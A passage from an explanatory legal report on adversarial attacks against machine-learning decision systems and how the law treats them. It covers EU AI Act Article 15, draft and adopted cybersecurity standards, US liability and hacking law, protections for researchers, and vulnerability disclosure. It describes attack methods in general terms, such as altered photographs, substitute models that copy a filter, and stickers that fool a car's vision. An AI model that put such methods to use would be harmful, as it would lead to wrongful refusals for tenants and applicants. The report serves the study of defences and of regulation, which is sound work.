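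The agency could itself become a provider if it used a general chatbot to judge applications, because that would change the chatbot's purpose. It would then have the provider's duties, including those in Article 15, and a small agency would struggle to meet them.

As a deployer, the agency must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. For biometric identification systems, the Act requires the logs to include the input that led to a match. It has no equally specific rule for a system that scores photographs of damp, so the agency could keep the scores but lose the photographs, and with them the evidence of tampering. The software company should tell the agency in its instructions to keep the original photographs too.

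### What the refused tenant can demand

Suppose the landlord's photographs bring the score down to 35, and the agency refuses the application. Article 86 of the AI Act entitles the tenant to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The Act also requires the agency to have told the tenant that it uses a high-risk AI system. A tenant who suspects a breach can complain to the authority that supervises compliance with the Act.

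Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that national or EU law authorises. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards. For contracts and consent, the GDPR itself lets people have a human intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

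A decision can fall under Article 22 even if an officer signs it. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the organisation that receives the score draws strongly on it. The tenant could make the same argument if officers nearly always follow the severity score. In 2025, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, so a bare formula would not be enough.

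If an officer does examine the case independently, Article 22 no longer applies. The AI Act's right to an explanation can still help, because it covers decisions people make based on an AI system's output.

These rights can expose an attack only indirectly. The agency could truthfully explain that the system found only slight damp, without knowing that the landlord had altered the photographs. But the tenant knows what the walls look like and can dispute that finding, and an officer who then looks at the photographs will probably see the damp.

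### The draft standard, prEN 18282

The Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers. The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to produce these standards by 30 April 2025, but most were late.

Their draft on cybersecurity, prEN 18282, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation" that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. That would exclude drawn-on stubble and many of the other crude tricks that real attackers prefer. A separate term, "model evasion", includes them because it covers any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs.

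The draft treats the two together and groups the measures against them under the five verbs in Article 15: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. Its testing requirements cover how to choose relevant attacks, how to design the tests, what to assume about the attacker's knowledge and which results are acceptable.

The draft also covers organisational measures. Nolte and colleagues had noted that Article 15 requires these for robustness but mentions only technical solutions for cybersecurity. For the housing system, an instruction to inspect the flat when a photograph looks suspicious could protect tenants better than any change to the model.

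The German standards body DIN published the draft on 15 May 2026 and took comments until 15 July. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards authority, still listed it as under development, while a related standard on quality management had already appeared. The draft's catalogue entry gives a planned publication date of 12 January 2027.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards could be published without a final formal vote if the result of the public enquiry was positive. The drafters would then address comments from the enquiry only in the next version. A published standard creates the presumption of compliance only once the EU's Official Journal includes a reference to it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will first review the standard and have the reference published if the standard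 accurately reflects the Act.

Providers may also be able to show compliance through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. Under the Omnibus, a high-risk system that falls under that act counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it fulfils certain conditions in the act. According to the preamble, this applies only to the extent that the product's declaration of conformity covers those requirements.

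### A standard already in force

A third standards body, ETSI, has already finished a more general document, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025). ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025, and national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to do the same. It covers all AI systems in use, high-risk or not, so a bank could apply it to a voice check that falls outside Annex III. It is voluntary, and following it does not by itself create a presumption of compliance with Article 15.

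ETSI requires developers and operators to design systems that "withstand adversarial AI attacks". Several of its provisions closely fit the housing example. A company that offers an API must apply controls, such as query rate limits, against attacks through it. A company that uses an outside component must assess the risks specific to AI. A developer that finds a threat it cannot resolve must inform the operator, who must inform the users.

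Rate limits would do little against a photograph that the landlord had perturbed using a substitute model. Disclosure would be more useful, because an agency that knew the image model was easy to fool could arrange more inspections. ETSI also recommends that developers help operators respond to model changes, for instance by offering fixed versions of an API. A fixed version would have helped the publishers whose Perspective scores changed without warning.

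ETSI's categories of people fit the tenant badly. "End-users" are employees and consumers who use an AI system, whereas the tenant is the person it assesses. "Affected entities", despite the name, are people and technologies that AI systems do not directly affect. The recommendation to support both groups after a security incident could therefore fail to cover a tenant who lost a home because of the incident.

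### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, which entered into force six days earlier, postponed them because the standards and many national authorities were not ready. The duties for uses listed in Annex III now begin on 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices, begin on 2 August 2028. The Commission may also limit how Article 15 applies to these products where their own safety laws give equivalent protection.

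The right to an explanation is in a different part of the Act from the postponed duties, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are also postponed. A refused tenant would therefore probably have to rely on the GDPR until December 2027.

A provider that lawfully sells even one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same type without meeting the new duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. For systems intended for public authorities, the 2024 Act set a final deadline of 2 August 2030. The housing system could therefore operate for years without meeting Article 15. It is also unclear whether an update to the image API would count as a change to the system's design, since the update could alter every score without the software company changing its own code.

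The exemption could discourage improvements, because retraining a model to resist attacks might count as a significant change and subject the system to all the duties.

### Whether a provider can comply

No known defence stops every adversarial example, so if providers had to guarantee resistance, they could not lawfully sell a high-risk system that uses images. Paragraph 1 makes the task harder by also requiring accuracy, which adversarial training often reduces. Providers have to work with current methods, although some researchers think accuracy and resistance are compatible in principle.

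Nolte and colleagues reply that the Act does not require immunity. Protection must suit the circumstances and the risks, given the system's purpose and the state of the art. The Act's rules on risk management also allow some risk to remain, if it is acceptable. The draft standard likewise offers no guarantee against all attacks, and it lets a provider use alternative measures where a technique is not reasonably attainable, if the provider justifies them in its documentation. ETSI also warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even with controls.

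This is the better reading of the law, but it creates a different danger, because a provider could test little, record that no perfect defence exists and call its measures appropriate. In 2024, the law firm Lewis Silkin advised companies to test their systems regularly, check outside suppliers and document their decisions, partly so that they could show they had taken "appropriate" measures. The advice is sensible, but companies can produce documents more easily than they can protect their systems, and an authority with few technical staff may find the documents easier to check.

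The requirement that measures be "appropriate" can still be meaningful, because many measures are cheap and already work. A company that screens CVs can usually remove invisible characters before its model reads them. A benefits system can require a second source of evidence before a refusal, and an agency can keep the original photographs. A provider that skipped such steps could hardly defend itself by saying that nobody can stop every perturbation. Cases will be harder when the only available defence makes the system less accurate for honest applicants. The provider then has to show that the protection is worth the extra errors, and the Act sets no numerical limit on them.

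## Liability, hacking law and disclosure in the United States

The United States has no general law like Article 15 of the EU's AI Act. If someone alters an input and a model gives a wrong answer about a person, American courts and regulators must apply older rules on accidents, credit, consumer protection and hacking. They have little experience doing so because few such cases have reached them.

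### Who pays for a wrong decision

In *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018), Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues imagined a consumer drone that injures someone because an adversarial example fooled its image recognition. The attacker may be impossible to find or unable to pay, so the injured person would probably sue the manufacturer for negligence or for selling a defective product.

In a negligence claim, the injured person has to show that the manufacturer did not take reasonable care. A well-known American test, from a 1947 case about a runaway barge, compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Failing to take the precaution is negligent if

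B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a lender could pay $50,000 a year to check applicants' documents against a second source. If altered documents would otherwise cause ten wrong decisions a year, each costing someone $8,000, the expected loss is $80,000, and the lender should have paid for the check.

Both sides of the negligence formula are hard to quantify for adversarial examples. Nobody knows how often attackers use them outside research, so P, the probability of harm, is a guess. If the precaution is adversarial training, B, the burden of taking it, includes extra mistakes on honest people's inputs as well as the cost of computing.

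Courts also consider what careful companies in the same industry do, and Siva Kumar and colleagues found no agreed standard for protecting against adversarial examples. An attacker could fool even the best image model available, and it was unclear whether a court would find a manufacturer negligent for using it. It was also unclear who would be liable when a manufacturer takes a model from a public academic collection, converts it for different software and runs it on a commercial cloud.

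A product liability claim can succeed without proof of carelessness if a defect made the product unreasonably dangerous. Courts had generally not held software vendors liable in this way for attacks on their products, but the 2018 paper suggested that new harms from machine learning might change this. One early sign of change came in May 2025, when a federal court in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI after a teenager's suicide, though that case did not involve an altered input.

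The drone is an easier case than most because it causes a physical injury. Someone who loses a loan or a week's work suffers a financial loss, and the "economic loss rule" often bars negligence claims for purely financial losses. Musser and colleagues list further obstacles: the company may owe the person no duty of care, its contract may disclaim any warranty, and federal courts reject claims from people who lack standing, which requires a concrete injury. They conclude that almost no case about a security failure produces a clear ruling on liability, even for ordinary software.

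Vassilev and colleagues state that their NIST guide to attacks on machine learning creates no legal standard, requirement or defence, but it could still serve as evidence. A claimant could cite it to show that a careful company would have known about adversarial examples by March 2025. The company could cite it to show that the main defences reduce accuracy or require a lot of computing. A court would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable, which Vassilev and colleagues deliberately leave open.

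### What a refused applicant can find out

People refused credit have fairly strong rights. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must generally respond within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report, and the applicant can get a free copy and dispute errors. These duties apply whether or not a model made the decision.

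Like the European right to an explanation, the notice can reveal an altered input only indirectly. But an applicant told that the lender was "unable to verify income" at least knows which document to ask about.

Some states are extending similar rights to other decisions. Colorado passed a broad law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the original law required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care and required annual impact assessments. Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the original law in April 2026.

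The replacement, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), drops both requirements and focuses on informing people. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The table compares the new law with federal credit rules.

| | Federal credit rules | Colorado's new law |
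|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Credit | Credit, jobs, housing, education, insurance, healthcare and public benefits, with exemptions |
| Explanation | Specific main reasons | The decision and the system's role in it, within 30 days |
| Correction | Errors in credit reports | Wrong personal data, but not scores or predictions |
| Human review | No general right | Where "commercially reasonable" |
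| Enforcement | Regulators and, for some breaches, the applicant | Only the state attorney general |

Under the Colorado law, a human reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, must consider the available and relevant primary evidence, and must not default to the system's output. This could protect against adversarial examples, because the reviewer would have to look at the original photograph. Developers must also tell deployers about known limitations and risks, which arguably include a known weakness to altered inputs. But a company does not count as a developer if someone builds its component into a system the law covers without its knowledge, so the supplier of a general image API may have no duty to disclose anything.

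The law does not require any system to resist attack, and it exempts content moderation and fraud prevention, including identity verification. It covers work only where there is, or may be, an employer-employee relationship. A courier who is an independent contractor and fails a selfie check would therefore probably get no explanation under it.

EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* criticises the law for its exemptions and for not letting individuals sue. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, but the attorney general must usually first give a company 60 days to correct the problem. The legislature provided $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need less than half of one full-time employee.

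In discrimination claims involving a system that several companies contributed to, the law requires courts to divide fault between developers and deployers according to their share of the blame. A contract generally cannot make one company cover the other's liability. The law has no such rules for other claims, so it does not settle who pays when an altered photograph leads to a wrong refusal that is not discriminatory.

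California's rules on automated decisions also begin to apply in January 2027. Businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions will have to notify people and generally let them opt out or appeal to a human.

### Whether sending an adversarial example is a crime

The main federal hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1984. One provision prohibits obtaining information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. Another prohibits intentionally damaging a computer without authorisation by knowingly sending a "program, information, code, or command". Prosecutors can bring charges under the Act, and victims can sue.

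In 2018, Siva Kumar and colleagues thought that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act might cover adversarial examples. If an attacker altered a cheque so that a bank's image model read a higher amount, prosecutors could argue that the image is code and that the bank's loss is damage. They could make the same argument about stickers on a stop sign that fool a self-driving car.

Two years later, *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) reached the opposite conclusion about a customer who sends adversarial examples to an image API. The customer doesn't bypass any barrier, because the provider lets customers send images. The Act defines damage as impairing the "integrity or availability" of data, a program, a system or information, but the model still works normally for the next customer.

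At the time, federal appeals courts disagreed about what it means to exceed authorised access. Three read the phrase narrowly, requiring a user to get around a technical barrier, while four read it broadly, so that breaking the terms of service could be enough. The table shows how the 2020 paper applied both readings, and the separate rule on damage, to different attacks.

| What the attacker does | Exceeds access, narrow reading | Exceeds access, broad reading | Causes damage |
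|---|---|---|---|
| Sends an adversarial example | No | No | No |
| Copies the model through queries | No | Possibly | No |
| Makes the model do a task it was not built for | No | Yes | Yes |
| Corrupts the training data | No | Possibly | Yes |
| Tampers with a model while someone downloads it | Yes | Yes | Possibly |

The paper treats adversarial examples differently from inputs that make a model do a new task, such as solving CAPTCHAs with a photo classifier. This distinction is hard to justify, because neither kind of input changes the model. If inputs that make a model do a new task impair the system's integrity, adversarial examples might too. Musser and colleagues also point out that the Act defines damage broadly.

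The Supreme Court settled most of the disagreement about access in *Van Buren v. United States* in June 2021. A police officer had used his own valid login to look up a licence plate for money. The Court held, six to three, that he had not exceeded authorised access, because he was entitled to use that database, whatever his reason. Siva Kumar and colleagues had predicted a narrow ruling. The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down, but did not decide whether a contract can deny access or only a technical barrier can. It also described damage and loss under the Act as technological harms, such as corrupted files, which weakens the argument that a bank's lost money counts as damage.

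An applicant who has been invited to upload a photograph already has permission to use the system. Face and voice checks are different because the model itself controls access. A thief who uses an altered voice clone to enter someone's bank account obtains information without authorisation, much as if they had used a stolen password. The 2020 analysis assumes a legitimate user, so its answer of "no" for adversarial examples should not be applied to this case.

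Fraud law covers many of the other attacks. The 2018 paper predicted that prosecutors would add charges of wire fraud, which means using electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money or property by deception. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case that prosecutors could pursue without a law about machine learning. According to federal prosecutors, a New Jersey man used wigs and fake driving licences to get past ID.me's face checks as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

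Musser and colleagues advise against amending the hacking laws. They expect that other laws already prohibit malicious attacks, and they warn that a new crime of "AI hacking" could be too broad. At present, a protester whose patterned glasses defeat a face-recognition system takes nobody's money and would probably commit neither hacking nor fraud under federal law.

Intellectual property law may also apply when someone copies a model to use as a substitute. After Tramèr and colleagues copied models in 2016, BigML replied that this law was an important deterrent. Siva Kumar and colleagues doubted this, because copyright protects code as written and a copied model need not share any of the original's code. Trade secret law might help a company, but only if it had taken reasonable precautions to keep the model secret.

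### Protection for researchers

Researchers who attack a commercial API from their own accounts have usually agreed to its terms of service. The 2020 paper used terms based on Google's, which ban reverse engineering, disrupting the service and building databases from its output. A single adversarial example breaks none of these rules, but training a substitute model on thousands of the API's answers might count as reverse engineering. Other providers can write stricter terms.

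Siva Kumar and colleagues argue that such terms add little security, because criminals ignore them, and may deter researchers from running useful tests. They also cite *Sandvig v. Barr*, a 2020 ruling by a federal court in Washington that planned academic research would not be a crime even though it would break websites' terms. After *Van Buren*, breaking the terms alone is unlikely to be a federal crime, though the open question about contracts leaves some doubt. A company can still sue for breach of contract or close the researcher's account.

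In May 2022, the Justice Department instructed federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. To qualify, researchers must act solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, try to avoid causing harm, and use the results mainly to improve security or safety. Looking for flaws in order to extort the owner does not count as good-faith research.

Testing whether an altered photograph fools a commercial API fits this policy well, but testing the same API for racial bias fits less clearly because bias is not obviously a security flaw. The policy gives researchers no rights they can enforce in court and does not bind state prosecutors or private companies.

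Current proposals address this gap with promises from companies. In 2024, a group led by Shayne Longpre proposed that AI developers commit not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts for testing models. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for people who find security flaws, published a standard promise that companies can adopt to authorise good-faith AI research and set aside conflicting terms of service. Both approaches are voluntary, so they protect researchers only against companies that have signed up.

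### A vulnerability note without a patch

When someone finds a flaw in ordinary software, they usually tell the company privately, wait for a fix and then publish. In March 2020, CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates such reports, published vulnerability note VU#425163 on adversarial examples. It covers classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of repeatedly adjusting a model's parameters to reduce its errors. Almost every neural network discussed so far was trained this way.

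The note's formal definition amounts to a targeted attack within a budget ε, in which the attacker can get any label they choose by changing the input by less than ε. CERT/CC describes ε as "arbitrary", but this cannot mean any distance, however small, because a neural network's scores normally change gradually as pixels change. Unless an image lies exactly on the decision boundary, its label therefore stays the same within some small distance. Certified methods calculate a distance within which the label is guaranteed not to change. The definition makes sense if ε is a change too small to matter to a person, but how small that is depends on the use, so two companies could reasonably disagree about whether they had fixed the same model.

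The note shows how poorly this weakness fits the usual form of a report.

| | Typical software flaw | VU#425163 |
|---|---|---|
| What is flawed | Particular versions of a product | A general method of training |
| Who hears first | The company that makes the product | Nobody, because the note concerns no specific product |
| Severity score | Up to 10 | 0, with the individual ratings left blank |
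| Remedy | A patch | No "specific practical solution" known |
| Effect of the remedy | The attack stops working | Attacks become harder |

The CERT/CC report would rank at the bottom of a list sorted by severity, but it includes serious examples. In one, researchers on a closed course used stickers on the road to make Tesla's Autopilot change lanes. CERT/CC estimates that known attacks take from seconds to weeks of computing time on ordinary equipment. It recommends adversarial training, testing the model against known attacks, and surrounding it with other protections.

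The existing system is better suited to more specific flaws. According to Musser and colleagues, the US national vulnerability database had only one entry about a machine-learning model in September 2022. It concerned a Proofpoint email filter that put its scores in message headers. Researchers used the scores to train a copy of the filter, then used the copy to write emails that got past the original. Proofpoint could at least stop revealing the scores, which would make the attack harder without retraining the model.

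### Why retraining is not patching

Musser and colleagues' report came out of a July 2022 workshop. One of the workshop's organisers, Jonathan Spring, had also helped write the CERT/CC note. Musser and colleagues explain that a weakness in a model comes from the interaction between its training data and training method, so there may be no faulty line of code to replace. Retraining can also introduce new weaknesses. Some companies retrain constantly, or adapt one model separately for many devices, so an attack or defence that works on one version may fail on another.

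The report therefore distinguishes between removing a weakness, by fixing the model or taking it out of use, and reducing the harm the weakness can do. Companies will more often have to settle for reducing the harm, so early decisions matter. For example, many software libraries shrink images with default functions that attackers can exploit. Developers can easily choose a safer function before training, but if they switch afterwards, the model often works badly unless they substantially retrain it.

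Musser and colleagues recommend managing the risk throughout a system's life. Before deployment, a company should decide where the model is safe to use and what other controls it needs. After deployment, it should watch for attacks and be ready to decide whether to keep a vulnerable feature running. In 2018, Siva Kumar and colleagues recommended that developers build in alerts, logs and plans for investigating attacks, which would help a court establish what had happened.

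The workshop's participants disagreed about disclosure. One thought that flaws without a patch should stay secret for longer, because publishing them helps attackers. Another replied that secrecy is useful mainly because it gives a company time to write a patch. If no patch is coming, users need to know about the flaw to protect themselves.

The second argument is stronger for adversarial examples in general, which attackers can already read about in hundreds of papers, than for a finished image that fools a particular bank's check. A researcher could tell the bank and its provider how often the attack works without publishing the image, much as the researchers in 2016 informed the companies they had attacked.

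### Where researchers can report AI flaws

Musser and colleagues found no trusted forum where companies could share information about attacks on their AI systems, and noted that companies may prefer not to look for flaws that would attract bad publicity. Since then, the US cybersecurity agency CISA has published a guide (January 2025) to voluntarily sharing information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities with the government and other companies, and the White House's AI Action Plan (July 2025) has called for a centre for sharing information about AI security threats.

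In October 2025, Google opened a separate reward programme for flaws in its AI products. It pays for attacks such as leaking private data or making a product take harmful actions, but not for jailbreaks or other problems with the content of a model's answers. A photograph that only makes a model give a wrong description would probably not qualify, even if another company's software used that description to refuse someone a loan.

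Reporting to one company at a time also works poorly for adversarial examples, because the same image may fool several companies' models. In 2025, Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws and a coordination centre that would pass reports to every affected company. The proposal would help most with attacks that transfer between models, but each company would still have to decide what to do about a weakness it could not fully remove.

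### Binding duties or existing law

The best evidence for binding security duties comes from ordinary software. Courts have had decades to develop a standard of care for it, but Musser and colleagues describe a "near total absence" of cybersecurity cases decided on their merits. There is little reason to expect faster progress with AI. Customers may not press vendors much for security either, because the person a model refuses is usually not the one who chose to use it. One workshop participant observed that adding a model to a product takes two lines of code, while adding defences can take hundreds. Congress has already imposed security duties in at least one field, on makers of internet-connected medical devices.

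The best evidence for relying on existing law is that regulators have already used it, without needing a technical definition of robustness. Musser and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, could treat exaggerated claims about a model's robustness as deceptive. In December 2024, the FTC took action against IntelliVision, a face-recognition company, partly because the company lacked adequate evidence for its claim that photographs and videos could not fool its software. A year earlier, the FTC had barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for surveillance, alleging that the company had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent harm from false matches.

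A single rule would also have to fit very different decisions. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) asked 777 people in the United States about automated decisions on mortgages, hiring, medical insurance and prison sentences. How participants weighed resistance to manipulation against accuracy and other goals depended heavily on the decision. They also saw manipulated results as failures of accuracy, which suggests that a provider's accuracy figure should account for attacks. In three of the four scenarios, they preferred a human to make the decision.

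One drawback of relying on existing law is that enforcement depends on the regulator's priorities. Musser and colleagues note that the FTC's authority to punish poor security as an unfair practice is uncertain. In December 2025, the agency set aside its own order against Rytr, an AI writing service, saying the order burdened innovation. The workshop's participants thought legal understanding was still too immature for a comprehensive law on liability for AI vulnerabilities.

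That argument is much weaker against narrower duties, such as disclosing known weaknesses and reviewing the original evidence. Colorado's law comes close to imposing these duties, but it exempts identity verification used to prevent fraud. In that setting, attackers have an obvious motive to deceive the model, and honest users can lose access to their money or work.
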